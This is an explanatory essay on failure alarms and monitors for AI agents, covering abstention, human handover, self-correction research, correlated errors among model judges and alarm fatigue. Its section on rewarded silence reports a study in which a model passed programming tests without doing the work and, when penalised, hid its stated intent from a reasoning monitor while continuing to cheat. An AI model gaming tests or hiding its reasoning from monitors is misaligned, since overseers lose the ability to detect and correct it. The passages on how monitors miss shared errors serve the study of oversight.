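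A third option is to abstain. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 answers are wrong, and its alarm flags 71% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. If the agent withholds every flagged answer, 29 wrong answers remain among 884, and the error rate falls from 10% to 3.3%. However, 116 customers get no answer, including 45 who would have received a correct one.

### Handing over to a person

Those 116 customers still need help, and a person can often provide it. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a monitor for agents that people build on low-code platforms, which require little programming. Such users may be unable to find out why their agent has failed. The monitor has three triggers:

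- *Repetition:* the agent calls the same tool with the same settings more than a set number of times, such as three.
- *Complexity:* the task needs delicate judgement, involves several systems or has high stakes.
- *Delay:* the task or a single tool call takes unusually long.

Unlike repetition and delay, which are signs of how the run is going, complexity is mostly a property of the task. A complexity trigger can therefore send work to a person before anything has gone wrong.

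When a trigger fires, the monitor sends a person the original request, the conversation, any partial results and the current state of the task. It adds a summary of what the agent was trying to do and which trigger fired. If the monitor reported only that the agent had failed, the person would have to start again without the agent's findings.

Xu found that the success rate rose from 75.78% in 512 runs without the monitor to 83.56% in 517 runs with it. Xu attributes the increase to the monitor's ability to predict failures and hand them over, but handover accounts for only about 0.2 of the 7.8 percentage points, so something else must have produced the rest. Only three of the 517 runs led to a handover, and only one of those succeeded. Without that one, the monitored agent would still have succeeded in 431 runs, or 83.4%.

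The runs also lasted an average of 10 microseconds without the monitor and 123 with it. Both times are far too short for a call to a language model, let alone for a person to take over a task. Xu presents the twelvefold increase as a serious drawback, but an extra tenth of a millisecond would be negligible in an agent that spends seconds on each step. Xu acknowledges that the test covered only one predefined type of failure. The triggers and the handover procedure are sensible proposals, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they work.

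An agent's handovers are also limited by how much time people have to review them. If an alarm wrongly fires on 5% of 10,000 sound tickets and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them takes the desk's staff about 83 hours. A quick automatic check before each handover would reduce this, as long as the check is good at recognising sound work.

### Does a second look help?

A language model's simplest response to an alarm is to reconsider its own answer. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by having models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes and answer again, with no outside information. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second.

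A little algebra explains how a review can do harm. Let *a* be the accuracy before the review, *f* the share of wrong answers that it corrects and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

The more accurate a model is, the more right answers a review can spoil. When *a* is 0.955, there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one. A review that corrected half of GPT-4's mistakes but spoiled 6.5% of its right answers would lower the model's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.5%.

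Huang and colleagues also reran the test after giving the correct answers to the program that controlled the reviews, so that a model reconsidered its answer only when it was wrong. GPT-3.5 then improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the same kind of problem, whereas reviews without the correct answers had slightly lowered its score. They included this comparison to criticize earlier studies that had used correct answers in this way, since a real agent would not have them. The comparison is also useful for designing alarms because the correct answers acted as an alarm with no misses or false alarms, which was enough to make the reviews helpful rather than harmful.

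Outside feedback can serve the same purpose, though less perfectly. A program can run the code a model has written, or compare a total with the figures it came from. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024), a survey of this research, found that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available. It found no convincing general success when the feedback came only from prompting a model, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction. Dubey's 2026 experiments fit this pattern, because naming the failed check was the only hint that clearly worked better than a fresh attempt.

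Later training results have weakened the 2023 conclusion. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a method that rewards a model for improving between its first and second answers. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on the second attempt. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Training used correct answers as outside feedback, but the model did not need that feedback afterwards.

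Other models may be able to correct themselves but fail to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the models lost an average of 64.5% of their ability to correct the mistake when it was in their own answer. Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap, even though the word carries no diagnosis. But every one of these answers contained a mistake, so the test could not show how often adding "Wait" would make a correct answer wrong.

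An alarm can limit that damage by restricting review to the answers it flags. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Reviewing every answer lowers accuracy by six percentage points (0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06). With an alarm that detects 71% of wrong answers and falsely flags 5% of right ones, accuracy rises by about 1.7 points (0.1 × 0.71 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.017). This assumes that the same 30% and 10% rates apply to flagged answers. The right answers the alarm flags are probably the ones the model was least confident in, so a review may spoil more than 10% of them. The gain would disappear if it spoiled about 47%.

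## When the alarm itself fails

All of these repairs depend on an alarm firing. An alarm can fail as silently as the process it monitors, and the process then seems to be working. If the support desk's count of unanswered tickets stops updating, it may stay at zero while tickets pile up.

Sloman treats introspection as a kind of perception, so it can be wrong. He accepts some philosophers' claim that people cannot be mistaken about how things seem to them, but only in the trivial sense that a voltmeter cannot be mistaken about what voltage it reports, which may differ from the voltage in the wire. He adds that the machinery for telling internal causes from external ones can also fail, as when a person with schizophrenia experiences their own thoughts as coming from outside. A software agent could make a similar mistake if it mistook a guess in its own notes for a tool's output and counted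 it as independent confirmation.

### Who watches the monitor?

If a process needs a monitor because it can fail silently, the monitor seems to need one too, and so on without end. Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, calls this regress the homunculus problem. A monitor relies on a model of the object level, much as the object level relies on a model of the world. If the monitor's model is wrong, questioning it requires another level, which has its own model.

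The usual reply is that a monitor can be much simpler than the process it watches. Pathfinder's check tested only whether one task had finished by its deadline. An engineer can test such a simple check in every case that matters, which nobody can do for a language model. The regress then ends at a part that people have verified. The Simplex architecture relies on the same idea, since its guarantee holds only if the small decision module works.

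This reply works only if the monitor keeps running when the process below it stops. Kennedy points out that if control passes from the object level to one monitor and then to the next, a failure at the bottom can shut down everything above it. She therefore runs all levels at the same time, so that none depends on another to hand over control.

A monitor can also stop running. A designer can make this visible by requiring the monitor to report regularly that it is running, and treating silence as a fault. A watchdog timer monitors the main program in the same way. A stopped monitor then causes a false alarm, which somebody will notice, but this method does not detect a monitor that keeps running with a wrong model.

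Suppose 1,000 of the support desk's runs fail, and its alarm catches 80% of failures when it is working but is out of order 1% of the time. It misses 200 failures that it could not recognise and 8 that it would have caught if it had been working. A second monitor that immediately detects 90% of the outages would let the alarm catch about 7 of those 8. A third level, watching the second, would add less than one. For outages, the regress soon stops mattering because each level has less left to catch. Adding levels that check whether the alarm is running would not catch the other 200 failures.

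To reduce those, a monitor has to judge more than whether something ran on time, and then simplicity becomes a weakness. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studies systems that save money by using a cheap model to answer and a cheap verifier to check it. When the verifier stayed the same, its blind spot grew as the answering model improved, because a stronger model's remaining errors are subtler. A better verifier reduced the blind spot but cancelled the savings. A deadline check avoids this problem because lateness is equally easy to detect however capable the agent is. The simple-monitor reply therefore works for failures with a plain, fixed sign, but gets weaker the more the monitor has to understand the work.

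### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Adding a different monitor seems a better way to reduce the 200 misses than adding a level. If two monitors each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of failures (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points are failures that neither monitor can detect, which might include a tool returning a plausible but wrong price. Out of every 100 failures, each monitor misses these 15 and 5 of the other 85. If the misses among the 85 are independent, both monitors miss about 0.3 of them (85 × (5/85)²), which brings the total missed by both to about 15.3%. A third monitor of the same kind would lower that only to about 15.0%.

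The second monitor has raised detection from 80% to just under 85%, rather than the expected 96%, but the false alarms of the two monitors still add up.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers often have one language model check another's work, partly to avoid a model's bias towards its own answers. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 33% agreement. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

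The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a checker misses. Suppose a checker works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches. If it also gets the wrong answer on half of the questions the other model failed, and those wrong answers match 60% of the time, it will accept 30% of the errors. With random matching it would accept about 17%. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared wrong answers as correct.

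Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much evidence a panel of judges provides. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses. The measure is the *effective* number of judges, which depends on the number of judges *n* and the average correlation *ρ* between their errors:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21. This made them equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of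 the time would both be wrong on about 5% of items instead of 0.6%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got a similar result with nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. However, adjusting for how much people disagreed about each item explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

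A correlation *ρ* can be converted into joint misses. If two monitors each miss a share *m* of failures, they both miss *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). For monitors that each miss 20%:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Failures both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent monitors | 4% |
| 0.21 | Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 7% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 10% |
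| 0.56 | Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 13% |
| 0.71 | The example with 15 invisible points | 15% |

The judges compared short texts and did not monitor agents, so the table only shows what correlations of this size would mean for a pair of alarms. Still, it suggests that for strong models, the example with a shared blind spot is more realistic than the calculation that assumes independent misses.

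Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three frontier models check whether agents' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. Low overlap does not establish that the errors are independent, though. If overlap means the share of all errors that both checkers made, two independent checkers would overlap by about 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time. The same overlap could therefore occur when accurate checkers make strongly correlated errors or when less accurate checkers err independently.

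Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written this material together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. Song also could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

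### Where independence might come from

Using judges from different companies seems to do little to make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company (0.42 and 0.40). The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

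Even a different kind of judge may make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated with those of decision models, a cheaper type of automated judge. Possible reasons include similar training and a shared tendency to read instructions too literally. Both also judged the same text against the same instructions.

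A monitor that uses different evidence has a better chance of catching an error. Dubey's totals check adds up figures, while the echo-state monitor measures how an agent behaves, so an error that looks normal to one may be obvious to the other. In one set of Dubey's runs, a language-model judge missed most of the corrupted contexts that the echo-state monitor caught. Neither the totals check nor the echo-state monitor can detect a plausible but wrong price from a tool, which would require a second source for the price.

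A designer also cannot find a shared blind spot by comparing the monitors with each other. In the example with 15 invisible failures in every 100, each monitor catches 80, about 75.3 of which the other also catches. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The same calculation here gives 80 × 80 / 75.3 = 85 failures. This estimate omits the 15 that neither monitor can see, so the pair appears to miss almost nothing. Only failures found in some other way, such as by reading a random sample of tickets, can correct the estimate.

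### Monitors that watch each other

Another answer to the regress is to arrange monitors in a loop, so that each has another watching it and there is no top level. In the early 2000s, Catriona Kennedy and Sloman built such a program. It controlled a vehicle that collected treasure, avoided ditches and recharged its energy supply in a simple simulated world called Treasure. The treasure gradually lost value, and the system "died" if its total value fell too low.

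The program consisted of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", grouped into modules for perceiving, reasoning, acting and monitoring. A monitor could read a trace of the rules that had recently fired. Kennedy describes how two monitors learned what a normal trace looks like:

1. In a protected environment, both monitors watched the vehicle's ordinary processing and stored the patterns of rules that went with each activity.
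2. The environment then allowed attacks on the object level only. The monitors took turns. While one detected and repaired the damage, the other recorded which rules its partner used to do so.
3. Finally, the environment allowed attacks on anything, including the monitors. Each monitor used what it had learned in the second phase to check its partner and repair it.

The second phase matters because a monitor is usually quiet and suddenly becomes busy in an emergency. A partner that had seen only quiet periods would treat the emergency activity as a fault and might disable the monitor just when the vehicle needed it.

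The monitor flagged a set of rules as failed and triggered a repair only if the rules' trace was unusual and the vehicle's situation had also become unexpectedly worse. If a working set of rules produces an unusual trace in 5% of checks and the situation unexpectedly gets worse in 4%, the two coincide in only 0.2% of checks, provided they are unrelated. But they may be related, since an unfamiliar danger can cause both without any fault in the rules. The test also delays the discovery of faults that have done no harm yet, such as a disabled ditch detector when there has been no ditch to detect.

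To repair a module, the monitor replaced it with a trusted backup copy. The experimenters tested this by inserting faults, such as damaging the vehicle's perception so that it couldn't see a nearby ditch. They also attacked the detection and recovery components. Kennedy and Sloman (2003) report in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection* that the system could recover from certain kinds of hostile code that caused it to make wrong decisions, even with some of its self-monitoring components disabled. As Sloman later put it, an intruder who wants to avoid detection therefore has to disable all the monitors at once.

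Two monitors can reach a stalemate in which each reports that the other is faulty. In Kennedy's design, the first monitor to reach a decision blocked the others until its action had made some progress. This stops the monitors from undoing each other's repairs, but it is dangerous if the fastest monitor is damaged. She therefore also built a version with majority voting among three monitors, each monitoring the other two. Training had to include the voting so that the monitors would classify it as normal.

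Voting makes a healthy monitor less likely to be repaired by mistake, but it also makes a faulty one more likely to be missed. If each monitor wrongly flags a healthy partner 5% of the time, and two must agree before a repair, the risk of a mistaken repair falls to 0.25%. But if each detects a faulty partner 80% of the time, both detect it only 64% of the time. Both figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent; if two monitors share a flaw, they can outvote the sound one.

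Kennedy recognised that a second monitor needs a different model of the system, since otherwise it has no basis for contradicting the first. She suggested that one monitor could track which rules fire while another tracks how the contents of memory change. This conflicts with her decision to reuse the same mechanisms at every level, which was meant to keep the monitors simple enough to learn about. It also conflicts with the training, which works only if a monitor behaves much the same when it repairs a partner as when it repairs the object level. Making the monitors more alike makes them easier to check, but they probably also share more blind spots.

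Another limit is that the backup copy restores code that someone has damaged, but also restores any mistake in the original. The support desk's duplicate filter has always run as written, so replacing it with a clean copy would change nothing. Kennedy accepts that immediate replacement is often insufficient and that the system then has to explain the failure before it can plan a repair. She also calls extending the method to large real systems a significant challenge, and her 2008 paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The experiments show that a closed loop of monitors can work against damage in a small world, but they do not test whether it can correct a mistaken assumption that all the monitors share.

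### When silence earns a reward

A warning score is only a sign of failure, so anything that rewards a low score can suppress the warning without fixing the fault, even if no one intends it.

Suppose engineers at the support desk try 100 changes to the agent's instructions and keep the ones that stop the repetition alarm. Twenty changes stop the loops. Another 30 only make the agent vary its wording, so that it repeats the same useless action in different terms. The engineers keep all 50, so 60% of the changes they keep have only hidden the problem. The alarm may have been quite accurate before the selection, but it is much less accurate afterwards because the engineers have kept changes that hide loops from it.

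Training applies the same pressure much more strongly, over many thousands of attempts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), mainly from OpenAI, studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by getting the tests to pass without doing the work, and it often stated this intention openly in its written reasoning. A second model, used as a monitor, could detect the cheating well by reading that reasoning. When training also penalised the first model heavily enough for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it largely stopped stating the intention but continued much of the cheating.

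That finding concerns misconduct, and there is less evidence that the same happens with ordinary incompetence. But the mechanism does not require deception. Training strengthens whatever lowers the score, and making a loop undetectable lowers it as well as eliminating the loop does. Models given feedback on their own activations could barely control them, but those experiments left the weights unchanged. Training changes the weights, so the result offers little reassurance.

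A system can also get worse in training without its monitoring showing it. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, further training on the answers that the verifier had rejected damaged the cheap model it was meant to improve, and the dashboard for tracking the system did not show the decline.

The safest remedy is to use the alarm to interrupt runs and keep its score out of training and selection. Developers can reward the result, such as whether the customer's database works again, and keep a second monitor that doesn't affect any decision about the agent. If warnings from the first alarm become rarer while those from the second monitor do not, the agent has probably learned to avoid the sign that the first alarm detects. This remedy gives up a training signal that is plentiful and easy to collect. It also works only for a while if engineers respond to every warning from the second monitor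 by changing the agent until those warnings stop.

### Alarms that nobody answers

An alarm can work as designed and still fail because people have stopped responding to it. The best-documented case is *alarm fatigue* in hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms the researchers examined, 88.8% were false.

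In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video to time nurses' responses to alarms. They found that nurses took longer to respond when their patients' monitors had produced more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busier periods could explain part of the delay. Still, one would expect this pattern if each needless alarm makes the next one less convincing.

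This changes the calculation for setting a threshold, which assumed that every warning gets a response. In the support desk's 10,000 runs, 1% fail. With a threshold of 45.5, the alarm detects 95 of the 100 failures and raises 2,871 false alarms. With a threshold of 56.5, it detects 71 and raises 495. If the staff check 90% of the warnings at the higher threshold but, worn down by the volume, only 40% at the lower one, they will find 64 failures at the higher threshold and 38 at the lower. To find 64 at the lower threshold, they would have to check about two-thirds of nearly 3,000 warnings.

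A program that learns can develop something like alarm fatigue, even though it does not get tired. An agent whose meta-management adjusts the attention filter may learn that most interruptions were needless and raise the threshold until it blocks the necessary ones too. Engineers may also raise the threshold by hand, particularly after a change of model has made the calibration wrong and the alarm goes off on most healthy runs.

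The desk can watch for this by recording what share of warnings get a response and how quickly. A simple check like this can end a regress. If someone needs to mute the alarm, the mute should expire after a fixed time, so that leaving it off requires a new decision.
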